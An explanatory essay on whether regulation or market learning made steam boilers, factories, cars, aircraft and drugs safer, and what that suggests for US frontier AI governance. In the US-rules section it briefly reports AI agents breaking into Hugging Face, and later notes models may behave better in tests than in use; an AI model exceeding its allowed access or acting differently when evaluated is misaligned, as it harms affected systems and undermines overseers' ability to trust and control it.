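# Did regulation or market learning make past technologies safe, and what follows for AI?

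## How dangerous technologies are made safer, and why AI policy looks back

Steam boilers, factory machines, cars and aircraft killed many people when they were new, and today they kill far fewer for the same amount of use. Economists, historians and engineers disagree about why. Some credit the makers, who learned from failures and had to pay for the harm they caused. Others credit laws that forced makers to do things they would otherwise have put off. For a long time this was a dispute among specialists in regulation. It is now part of the politics of artificial intelligence (AI), because frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have only a few years of accidents behind them, so people who argue about how to govern them have to use evidence from older machines.

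Both sides of the debate often use the same evidence. Jason Crawford, who writes on the history of technology, draws on factories and cars to argue for learning from use and making companies pay for harm. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants a federal regulator for advanced AI like the one for aviation. The historical record is consistent with both views. American road deaths per mile driven, for instance, fell for decades before Congress regulated car design in 1966 and kept falling for decades afterwards.

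### Six tools

Learning in use means releasing a technology, watching what goes wrong and fixing it. With Windows, for example, computers send Microsoft reports when a program crashes, engineers look for common causes, and the company ships fixes every month. AI companies call their version iterative deployment. The method suits products whose individual failures do little damage, as long as someone notices the failures and fixes can reach copies already in use.

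Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one causes, gives a company a reason to look for dangers before they hurt anyone. Asbestos shows that liability can be powerful but slow. In 1973 a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for an insulation worker against asbestos manufacturers, decades after the industry had evidence that the dust damaged lungs. By 1982 such claims had driven Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, into bankruptcy, which was a clear warning to other manufacturers. But a company cannot pay more than it is worth, and many of the workers were already ill or dead.

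Insurers that expect to pay for accidents have a reason to prevent them, and they sometimes hire inspectors. Underwriters Laboratories, now UL, began in Chicago in 1894, when fire insurers backed an engineer named William Merrill to test electrical equipment. This is private certification, in which a non-government body tests and approves products. UL could not ban anything, but its mark mattered because insurers, and later shops and building inspectors, turned away goods that lacked it.

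Mandatory standards put the requirement into law. Congress tried this early with steamboats and needed three attempts. The Steamboat Act of 1838 required inspectors to check that boilers were safe but did not define "safe", so inspectors used their own judgment. The 1852 Act listed the permitted boiler materials, required a pressure test with water, and made pilots and engineers obtain licences. In 1865 the *Sultana*, badly overloaded and running on a poorly repaired boiler, blew up near Memphis and killed an estimated 1,700 people or more. The boat had violated existing rules that nobody had enforced. In 1871 Congress created a central inspection service with uniform qualifications for its inspectors.

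Approval before use is stricter than a recall system. Nobody may sell or operate the product until a public authority accepts evidence that it is safe, as with a new drug in the United States. This bars companies from selling products whose dangers nobody understands, which a recall system allows, but it delays useful products along with harmful ones.

Accident investigation and incident reporting supply the facts that other safety measures depend on. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American plane crashes, publishes the probable cause and recommends changes, but it cannot fine an airline or write a rule. NASA has run a separate reporting system for near misses since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers use it to report their own mistakes in confidence, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation.

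In practice industries mix these tools, so "regulation or the market" poorly describes the choice that most of them faced. For example, federal workplace rules require some electrical equipment to be approved by a private laboratory such as UL, and a plaintiff who can show that a company broke a mandatory standard has a stronger case in court.

### What five American agencies can do

Proposals for AI often take the form "an agency like" some existing one. The agencies that people name have very different powers.

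| Agency | Before sale or operation | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), cars | Writes safety standards. The maker certifies its own cars, and no official approves them | Tests cars it has bought, investigates defects, can order a recall |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), aircraft | Must certify the design, the production system and each aircraft | Can order repairs across a fleet, or ground it |
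| Food and Drug Administration (FDA), new drugs | Can halt human trials, and decides whether the trial evidence permits sale | Collects reports of side effects, can require new warnings or withdraw approval |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reactors | Licenses both construction and operation | Stations inspectors at power plants, can order a shutdown |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), workplaces | Writes standards. An employer needs no OSHA licence to open | Inspects, usually without warning, and fines. Needs a court order to stop dangerous work |

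Suppose a company has just finished training a frontier model. Under an agency like NHTSA, it would self-certify that the model met the published standard and release it the same day. The agency would intervene later if its own tests or user reports showed a defect. Under an agency like the FAA, the company would submit its evidence and wait for approval. Under an agency like the NRC, it would have needed permission before it started building the model. An agency like OSHA would have no say over the release, but it could inspect how the company used the model on its own premises. People who want "an NHTSA for AI" and people who want "an FAA for AI" both want a federal regulator, but they disagree on the main question, whether a model may be released before an official approves it.

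People can misjudge how a product is regulated if they know only which agency oversees it. The FDA requires trials before a company sells a new drug, but it does not approve dietary supplements before sale. The FAA lets authorised employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the checking.

### Why credit is hard to assign

Comparing deaths before and after a safety law shows almost nothing about whether the law worked unless we also know how fast deaths were already falling. Suppose a machine kills 100 people a year. Ten years later it kills 80, and Congress passes a law. Ten years after that it kills 64. Deaths fell by a fifth in each decade, so if the old trend would have continued anyway, the law did nothing. If deaths had instead dropped to 50, the law might deserve credit for 14 of the 30 lives saved each year.

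The timing of laws makes their effect on safety harder to judge. Congress passed the 1852 steamboat law 33 days after the *Henry Clay* burned on the Hudson, killing at least 70 people. Legislators tend to act after unusually bad periods, which tend to be followed by more ordinary ones with or without a new law.

Law also follows practice. If three-quarters of manufacturers already fit a guard when the government requires it, the law can change only the remaining quarter, though these may well be the most dangerous makers. Safety also improves for other reasons. People grow richer and pay more for it, engineers build better roads, and surgeons save victims who would once have died. Railways took passengers off the rivers in the same decades that Congress was tightening the steamboat rules.

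None of this automatically favours the market side, because a manufacturer may improve its product when it sees a law coming. That improvement will then appear in the figures as part of the trend "before regulation".

Researchers can estimate a law's effect by extending the trend from before the law and checking whether deaths fell faster than that trend. If the law applied in only some states, a better method is to compare the change in deaths in states with and without it. This accounts for anything that was improving everywhere at once, but the states that acted may already have been different. Random selection gives the best evidence. California's workplace regulator has chosen some of the firms it inspects at random, so the inspection is the only systematic difference between those firms and the ones not chosen. Aviation regulators are not assigned at random, and the evidence tends to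 be weaker for larger institutions.

### American AI rules in December 2026

No federal statute requires an AI company to pass a safety test before it releases a model. The main federal instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and oversight by company boards, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

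The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report. They are also to announce by then how they will introduce controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by that date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Of the six tools, this arrangement is closest to private certification, but it lacks the insurers and shops that made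 UL's mark effective.

Oversight that year was not entirely voluntary, however. In June the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two of its models for a time, and OpenAI made significant changes to one of its own at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies objected, and their complaints contributed to a plan for an independent body that would vet models and report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) described the plan in July, the same week that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, published a similar one. The body would be modeled on FINRA, which brokerage firms fund and which polices them under the Commission's authority. The administration had not decided what tests the body would run or who would pay for it, and two months later it announced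 the Accord.

States have some binding rules. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. AI companies also face lawsuits, including a class action against OpenAI over a July 2026 incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Liability is therefore already a factor for AI developers, though the courts have yet to decide how far it extends.

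The bills in Congress differ as much as the agencies do. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would cover any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up the model) on request. Deploying a system without taking part would cost at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that took part could release its model however badly the tests went. This makes the programme less strict than approval before use, which it otherwise resembles. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, possibly with licences, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed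 it.

OpenAI itself has asked for something similar. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes compulsory federal evaluation of the most capable models before release. A centre in the Commerce Department would evaluate the models and could recommend changes, but could not "approve or block deployments". If the centre missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. The proposal also includes yearly outside audits and incident reports, and would replace state laws on the same risks with a single federal law.

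The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a review process in place, and it would permanently ban superintelligence. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, calls the agency the Department of Artificial Intelligence and describes what amounts to a permit system for work on advanced AI, with the department's secretary deciding which systems count as "advanced". Requiring permission to develop AI is closer to the NRC's construction licence than to anything the FAA does. Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison.

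The effect of the ban would depend largely on how the bill defines superintelligence. The term usually means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, and the sponsors' press release refers to systems that "surpass human intelligence". But the bill's summary, by Sanders and Casar, uses a lower threshold of capabilities that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks. A ban based on that threshold could take effect much sooner.

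Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that a bipartisan House proposal would instead limit state power, allowing the federal government to override state AI laws for three years. It would also write existing federal programmes into law. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it under the new Democratic majorities.

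### What the public says it wants

Polls find large majorities for AI safety rules, but "rules" could mean any of the tools above. In April and May 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 American adults. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred faster development with fewer rules. Those who wanted to keep rules could favour NHTSA's approach, the FAA's or just a stricter privacy law. Seventy-two per cent said independent experts should carry out safety evaluations, which either private auditors like the Accord's or a federal agency could do.

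A survey of 2,000 adults that autumn came closer to the question of approval. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. That figure combines people who want a test with people who want a ban, and it concerns AI more advanced than the models companies now release. Public support, however large, also cannot show that an agency would work. Boilers kept exploding after the steamboat law of 1838, which was also a response to public outcry.

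## Factories and cars: the case for learning in use and paying for harm

Factories are the best example for people who doubt that safety needs a regulator, because factory injuries fell steeply while government inspection barely functioned. Jason Crawford describes this decline in *Someone has to get hurt, occasionally*, an essay for The Roots of Progress that draws mainly on the work of the economist and historian Mark Aldrich.

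### How the factory argument runs

In the nineteenth century, American employers and workers thought safety was each worker's own responsibility. The attitude came from craft workshops, where a man with a hand tool mostly endangered himself. In a factory, somebody could start a machine without knowing that a repairman was working on it. Managers blamed such accidents on carelessness, and as long as they did, nobody had much reason to redesign the machine.

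The courts let employers go on thinking this way. An injured worker could sue, but the employer owed nothing if it could show that the worker had been at all negligent, that a fellow employee had caused the accident, or that the danger was an expected part of the job. By one estimate, only one in eight workers who sued received anything.

Then, mostly during the 1910s, state legislatures adopted no-fault compensation, which Germany had introduced in 1884 and Britain in 1897. Employers now owed a payment on a fixed scale for almost any injury at work, whoever was to blame, and workers gave up the right to sue for more. A death that had cost a company hundreds of dollars now cost a few thousand, and some insurance premiums rose fivefold. Companies could no longer reduce these costs by disputing fault, so they had a stronger financial incentive to prevent accidents.

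So companies hired safety engineers, who fenced off moving parts and invented locks that kept a machine from starting without its guard. Ford's engineers gave their improved designs to toolmakers, and machines eventually came with guards as standard. Insurers inspected factories and passed on what they had learned from other clients. At first, some small firms paid a premium set for their whole industry, so a careful shop paid as much as a dangerous one. Insurers later tied premiums partly to each employer's own record.

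Steel injuries fell from 80.8 per million hours worked in 1907 to 9.7 in 1939, a drop of 88 per cent. Some of that came from shorter hours and lower staff turnover. At one steel company, workers in their first 30 days had accidents at twelve times the average rate. After allowing for hours and turnover, Aldrich estimates that safety technology and practices cut injury rates by 3.7 per cent a year between 1926 and 1945, or about 50 per cent in all. But this estimate covers a later period than the compensation laws, and it measures the effect of everything the safety departments did, regardless of why companies set them up.

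Crawford concludes that making companies pay for harm and letting them find the cheapest way to avoid it worked better than any rules he can imagine a legislature dictating. He quotes Aldrich's view that laws specific enough to enforce were too rigid for the variety of factories and soon became obsolete as new machinery arrived.

He wants AI developers to look for dangers in advance rather than release first and pay for harm later. In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, also for The Roots of Progress, he calls learning from disasters a reliable path to safety with one problem, that "people had to die before safety measures were put in place". He regards the growth of testing before release, including drug trials, as fundamentally good. But he worries about an agency that must review every AI system and demands proof of safety before approving it. He thinks this could turn out like nuclear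 power, where in his view approvals dried up and progress stalled for decades. He prefers the federal approach to self-driving cars, which companies have developed and deployed in cautious steps.

### What compensation and inspections did

The compensation system was itself created by law, and employers did not volunteer for it. Crawford credits reformers such as Crystal Eastman, who investigated a year of serious work accidents around Pittsburgh, and the journalist William Hard. U.S. Steel and DuPont did start safety programmes before the new laws, perhaps because large companies had the most to lose from bad publicity. Workers pushed very little for safety. Of more than 50,000 recorded strikes in the building and coal trades in the last two decades of the nineteenth century, eleven were directly about it.

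Inspection looks ineffective in this history partly because states hardly tried it. They typically had fewer than one inspector per thousand workshops, and juries often acquitted the manufacturers whom inspectors took to court. Europe would make a better comparison, since strict rules on machine guards came first there. Aldrich thinks those rules turned employers' attention from preventing injuries to compliance. Crawford's argument depends on how European factories compared with American ones, but he says he does not know which ended up safer.

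Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi tested the effect of compensation more directly. In work published in 1989 and 1990, they compared job deaths among American workers whose states and industries offered different benefits. They estimated that deaths would be between a fifth and a third higher without workers' compensation. They looked at deaths because generous benefits also encourage workers to report minor injuries, which can make a safer workplace look more dangerous.

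In coal mining, by contrast, fatal accident rates rose when states moved from lawsuits to no-fault compensation, according to Price Fishback's 1987 study of the early twentieth century. Miners worked in scattered underground rooms, were paid by the ton and seldom saw a foreman. Compensation reduced the loss to a miner's family if he was hurt or killed taking a risk to dig more coal, and supervising him was expensive for the company. Fishback's result limits Crawford's lesson. Charging the employer for harm works when the employer controls the danger, as the owner of an unguarded lathe does.

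California chose some firms for safety inspections at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson matched 409 firms in hazardous industries that were inspected this way between 1996 and 2006, each with a similar firm that was eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent more in the inspected firms than in the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent more. The researchers found no loss of jobs, sales or creditworthiness.

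The 9.4 per cent fall measures what inspections added when all these Californian employers already paid for injuries through workers' compensation, so it isn't directly comparable with Aldrich's 50 per cent. Since inspections reduced injuries further, paying for harm had not led employers to take every worthwhile precaution. The study covers ordinary, frequent injuries that inspectors know how to prevent, so it is weak evidence about rare disasters.

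### Cars before and after 1966

Carmakers in the 1950s blamed accidents on "the nut behind the wheel", much as factory owners had once blamed workers. In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader accused the industry of knowing how to protect people in a crash but spending its money on styling instead. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966, and the first federal standards took effect in January 1968. Among other things, they required seat belts, dual brakes, padded instrument panels and a steering column that absorbs energy when the driver hits it.

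*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015), by a statistician at the car safety regulator NHTSA, estimates that these technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. This is the largest official estimate of the benefits.

He shows how the calculation works in a conference paper with the same title, *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*. His example starts with 1,000 unbelted drivers who die in head-on crashes in cars built to 1960 standards. Energy-absorbing steering columns reduce these deaths by 12.1 per cent, leaving 879. Three-point belts reduce the remaining deaths by 42 per cent, leaving 510, and air bags reduce those by 25.3 per cent, leaving 381. Each percentage applies only to the deaths that the earlier devices did not prevent, so the reductions compound and can't simply be added together.

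Kahane works backwards to estimate how many lives were saved. He starts with 381 recorded deaths in modern cars, removes the benefit of the air bags, then the belts, then the steering columns, and arrives at 1,000 deaths that would have happened without them. The 619 survivors are an inference, which he calls "a leap of faith" because nobody can identify them.

By this method, safety technology prevented 0.85 per cent of potential deaths among car occupants in 1966 and 56 per cent in 2012. Kahane counted technologies whether or not a law required them, so the increase doesn't settle the matter in Nader's favour. His total includes devices that carmakers fitted before any federal rule and some that no rule ever required, such as pretensioners, which tighten seat belts in a crash. Better door locks, which he credits with saving 42,135 lives, began as an industry standard that the government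 later adopted.

Seat belts account for more than half of the total, and their history doesn't clearly support either side. Federal law required belts in new cars from 1968, but most people didn't wear them. The biggest jump in lives saved, from about 4,800 a year in 1984 to 11,300 in 1988, came when states began requiring people to buckle up. The federal regulator helped bring about those laws. In 1984 the Transportation Department said it would require air bags or automatic belts unless states covering two-thirds of the population passed belt laws, and carmakers then paid for campaigns to pass them.

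Defenders of market learning reply by pointing to the fall in deaths per mile. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) puts the 1907 rate at 40.35 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, but mileage for those years is very uncertain. The National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* dates the first mileage estimate to 1923, when the rate was 18.65. By 1959 it had fallen to 5.17, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Transportation Indicators for Motor Vehicles and Airlines* (2003). The rate fell by about 3.5 per cent a year over those 36 years, with no federal standards for car design.

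Whether the death rate fell faster after 1966 depends on the starting year. Figures from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics show the rate rising from 5.06 in 1960 to 5.30 in 1965. Measured from 1965, it fell by 3.7 per cent a year to 1990, slightly faster than either before or after the war. Measured from 1959, it fell by 2.9 per cent a year, slower than in either period. A reader could not identify the date of the 1966 Act from this series alone.

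| Year | Road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | Potential occupant deaths prevented by vehicle technology (Kahane) |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 5.30 | 0.7% |
| 1975 | 3.35 | 8.7% |
| 1985 | 2.47 | 17.4% |
| 1990 | 2.08 | 26.3% |
| 2000 | 1.53 | 40.8% |
| 2010 | 1.11 | 54.5% |

Between 1965 and 1975 the death rate fell by more than a third, but Kahane estimates that safer vehicles prevented less than a tenth of potential deaths in 1975. Most of the early fall had other causes, and he points to the ageing of the baby boomers, who began driving around 1965 and had reached their late twenties a decade later, the new interstate highways, and the 55-mile-an-hour speed limit. From 1960 to 2012, Kahane finds, occupant deaths per mile fell by 81 per cent. Vehicle technology alone would have cut the risk by 56 per cent and everything else by 57 per cent, and these two reductions compound to 81 per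 cent.

"Everything else" includes a lot of government action. The United States built highways, licensed drivers and put up traffic lights long before it regulated dashboards, so the decline before 1966 is poor evidence of what carmakers do when left alone. The almost empty first row of the table is better evidence, and it suggests they did little to make cars safer. But Kahane compares against cars of the mid-1950s, so he doesn't count earlier improvements such as four-wheel brakes.

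### Whether protected drivers take more risks

Sam Peltzman made a more radical objection in *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975). If seat belts make crashes less dangerous, driving fast becomes less risky, so people will do more of it. Economists call this offsetting behaviour, or the Peltzman effect. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to American death rates from 1947 to 1965, based on factors such as income, alcohol and the number of young drivers. He then projected it forward to estimate how many people would have died without the new rules. Engineering studies implied that actual deaths would be well below the projection, but they were about the same. Fewer occupants had died than projected, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists had.

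Kahane's figures cannot refute this, because estimates of survival in a crash do not measure whether there are more crashes. Suppose 1,000 serious crashes kill 100 drivers, and a new device halves the risk of dying in each. If people drive as before, 50 die. If they drive more aggressively and have 1,400 crashes, 70 die. If they have 2,000 crashes, 100 die, as many as without the device. In all three cases, a researcher who studies only crashed cars will correctly report that the device halves the risk of dying in a crash. Kahane says his total assumes "the same driving behaviors" with and without the equipment.

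Other researchers tested Peltzman's claim with different data, and most did not find full offsetting. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, rejected his assumptions, model and data, and pointed to evidence he had left out. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving in the national figures, but the engineering benefits far outweighed it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and, unlike him, found little or no offsetting. Such results depend heavily on what goes into the model because they rest on one country and a few decades of annual figures.

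Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, followed 1,307 individual drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, including people who had no accidents. In that time, 271 of the drivers switched to a car with an air bag. Neither air bags nor antilock brakes had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and the researchers concluded that drivers were trading the extra safety for quicker trips.

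That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Only 16 accidents in the original sample involved an evident injury or worse. The central estimate was that air bags made such an injury 20 per cent less likely, but the margin of error ran from roughly 70 per cent less likely to 30 per cent more likely. That range is consistent with drivers offsetting all of the air bags' protection or not changing how they drove at all.

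State seat-belt laws offer a better test because states adopted them at different times and researchers can count every road death, including those in any extra crashes. Cohen and Einav's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003) found that belt use reduced deaths, though by much less than NHTSA assumed, and found no significant support for the idea that belted drivers take more risks. Anderson and colleagues later repeated the study with 22 more years of data. They found that laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9 per cent fewer occupant deaths, according to the entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*.

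The argument is still going. In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) note that estimates based on crash tests and crash reports show seat belts cutting deaths by 40 to 60 per cent, while studies of whole states find about 10 per cent. They attribute the gap to methods that ignore how people drive. But part of the gap arises because statewide figures include people whose belt use doesn't change. If belts halve the wearer's risk and a law raises belt use from zero to a fifth of motorists, deaths fall by a tenth even if nobody drives differently.

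Peltzman has since called his study "a primitive piece of work", in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He still defends the principle that people respond to protection, and says his critics dispute only the size of the response. In Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, the economist David Henderson adds that the theory doesn't require the response to cancel the whole benefit. He cites a study of NASCAR racing, where a compulsory head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers but accidents per race rose. Ordinary motorists probably offset some of the benefit too. If so, the estimate of 613,501 is too high, but the belt-law studies make it very hard to believe that the true number is near zero.

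### From cars to licensing AI

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the free-market think tank R Street Institute, generalises from histories like these in *Permissionless Innovation* and later writing on AI. He argues that people discover most of a technology's dangers, and most remedies, by using it. Requiring a licence first means fewer trials, so people find fewer errors and learn less. A society that allows no risky experiments may therefore end up less safe as well as poorer. Thierer accepts lawsuits, recalls and enforcement against companies that do harm, but he objects to requiring permission by default.

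Air bags also support the case for learning in use. Early designs inflated hard enough to kill some children and small adults in low-speed crashes. Winston and colleagues mention a count of more than 100 such deaths. Manufacturers and regulators learned the scale of the problem from cars on the road and redesigned the bags. The regulator has been learning in use as well: since 1975, NHTSA has published 82 evaluations of safety technologies using data from real crashes.

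Nader complained that carmakers did not act on what they had already learned. Some American cars offered factory-fitted lap belts as an option from 1956, but no federal rule put them in every new car until 1968. Trial and error can reveal that a rigid steering column kills drivers, but it does not make a company pay for a better one if customers are not asking for it. Maheshri and Winston would answer that customers had reasons for not asking. By their figures, only 19 per cent of Americans wore the belts they had already paid for even in 1985, and many may have judged the bother greater than the benefit. Crawford's factory history suggests a less flattering explanation. He found that workers noticed the daily nuisance of goggles and guards much more than the rare disasters these prevented, and he concluded that safety seldom comes from the people at risk.

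The history of car safety is only partial evidence against Thierer's view, because the 1966 Act had carmakers certify their own cars and did not create the kind of licensing he opposes. Congress forced carmakers to use protections that engineers already understood, but left them free to try new ones.

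## Aircraft, drugs and nuclear power: the case for approval before use

In the United States, makers of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors, unlike carmakers, need the government to approve the safety of a new product before they sell it. People who want the government to decide which AI models companies may release usually point to one of these three industries.

### Amodei's proposal

Amodei, the most prominent of these advocates, runs a company that would have to obey the rules he wants. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He wants regulation modelled on agencies like the FAA.

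A company that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to submit it to qualified third-party testers, who would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over the AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or reverse it.

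Amodei used to ask for less regulation. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, AI looked likely to become dangerous, but nobody knew in what form, so an early law would probably have imposed pointless tests and missed the main risks. He says Anthropic's voluntary safety policy showed that when requirements are rigid, the ones that hardly matter can easily take up 95 per cent of the effort. Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws such as California's SB 53, which let a company release a model even if it has to publish alarming test results. It hoped that disclosure would produce the evidence for a better-aimed law. Amodei thinks that evidence arrived with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that revealed serious risks to cybersecurity.

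Anthropic (2026) published a framework alongside the essay. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The framework is less strict than the comparison with aviation suggests. The FAA must certify an airliner before it can carry passengers, but the framework does not require developers to get official approval before releasing a model. A developer would publish its own test results on release and regularly hire an independent evaluator to review its risk reports. If the evaluation was missing or inadequate, or if the agency found a significant risk of catastrophe, the agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic offers these powers as options for legislators to combine.

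The testers are the weak point, since Anthropic concedes that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes OpenAI's proposal for leaving measurement methods and assessors largely unspecified.

### When approval works

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that the power to require tests and the power to veto products are each stronger when an agency has both. A drug company runs more trials than it otherwise would, because the FDA's standard for sale is higher than the company's own. It also has to keep the agency's trust, since much of its future profit depends on drugs the agency has yet to approve. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts this with AI, where rich companies can budget for fines. The incentive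 to run tests weakens once a drug is on the market. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

Drugs suit this system unusually well. A molecule stays the same after approval, regulators know to look for liver damage, and a trial with thousands of patients can measure how often it happens. An AI model can change after approval, because users can retrain it or connect it to new tools, and it may behave better in tests than in use. Thieves can also copy it before release, whereas a failed drug in a laboratory endangers almost nobody. Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles are enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. Developers would find it difficult to hide their work, though, as long as training a frontier model takes a huge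 data centre.

They don't rule out approval for AI. American drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and they suggest starting with lighter rules and learning from them. They acknowledge that a catastrophe could happen before the regulator has learned enough.

### Aviation

Aviation businesses pressed the government for safety standards because they feared that untested aircraft and pilots would cause disasters, according to the FAA's *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation*. The resulting Air Commerce Act of 1926 introduced pilot licences and airworthiness certificates, and required the Commerce Department to investigate accidents. So approval in aviation began partly as a way for companies to win passengers' trust.

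The other parts of the system came later, often after a crash. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. NASA's confidential reporting system grew out of this accident, and the FAA ordered airlines to fit devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground.

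Manufacturers later built a better version, and the FAA required that too. Pilots' voluntary reports then showed that it sometimes gave false alarms, which led crews to ignore it. A joint government and industry team identified the causes, and reports of false alarms fell, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018). Investigators, manufacturers, pilots and the regulator all helped make the device work.

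That team, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, was formed in 1997. American airlines had just had 13 major fatal accidents in 30 months, killing 841 people, and a White House commission wanted the fatal accident rate cut by 80 per cent in ten years. According to AeroSafety World (2007), to prevent crashes in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground, the team's analysts took ten well-documented accidents, set out the chain of events in each and listed 106 changes that might have broken those chains. Others then chose the changes that were effective, affordable and quick enough to make. Membership was voluntary, and nobody could pass on sensitive data without the owner's consent.

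The team estimated that it had cut the risk of fatal accidents by 73 per cent by 2007, a figure that depends heavily on its own judgment of how far its projects would have reduced the risk of past accidents. The FAA reports an 83 per cent fall in fatality risk from 1998 to 2008 and credits new aircraft and regulations as well as the team. Material that NHTSA (2016) published credits the team alone with an 83 per cent fall over ten years.

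Over the two decades to 2018, deaths per passenger on American airlines fell by 95 per cent. The starting point was a bad period, but the longer-term decline is also steep. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimate that, worldwide, one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22.

Federal certification was 70 years old when the safety team began work, so it cannot by itself explain the improvement that followed. Shared learning probably did more in those years. But the airlines that cooperated already needed federal permission to fly, and FAA inspectors could more closely scrutinize any airline that ignored a risk the team had identified. Airlines also had a financial motive, since the team estimated that accidents cost an average of $90 per flight and expected its plan to cut that to $32. No country has tested whether airlines would share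 data as freely without a regulator overseeing them.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the standard example of certification failing. Boeing gave the aircraft software that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's readings. False readings triggered the software on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the design, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, and Boeing made the software more powerful after giving the agency an early safety analysis. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the software wasn't fixed, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

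Supporters of approval can reply, correctly, that Boeing had come close to certifying itself. But the FAA delegates because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, and an AI regulator would likewise know less than the developer. Anthropic's framework would require evaluators to have no financial interest in the developer. It also suggests that agencies assign highly rated evaluators at random, so that companies cannot pick a lenient one.

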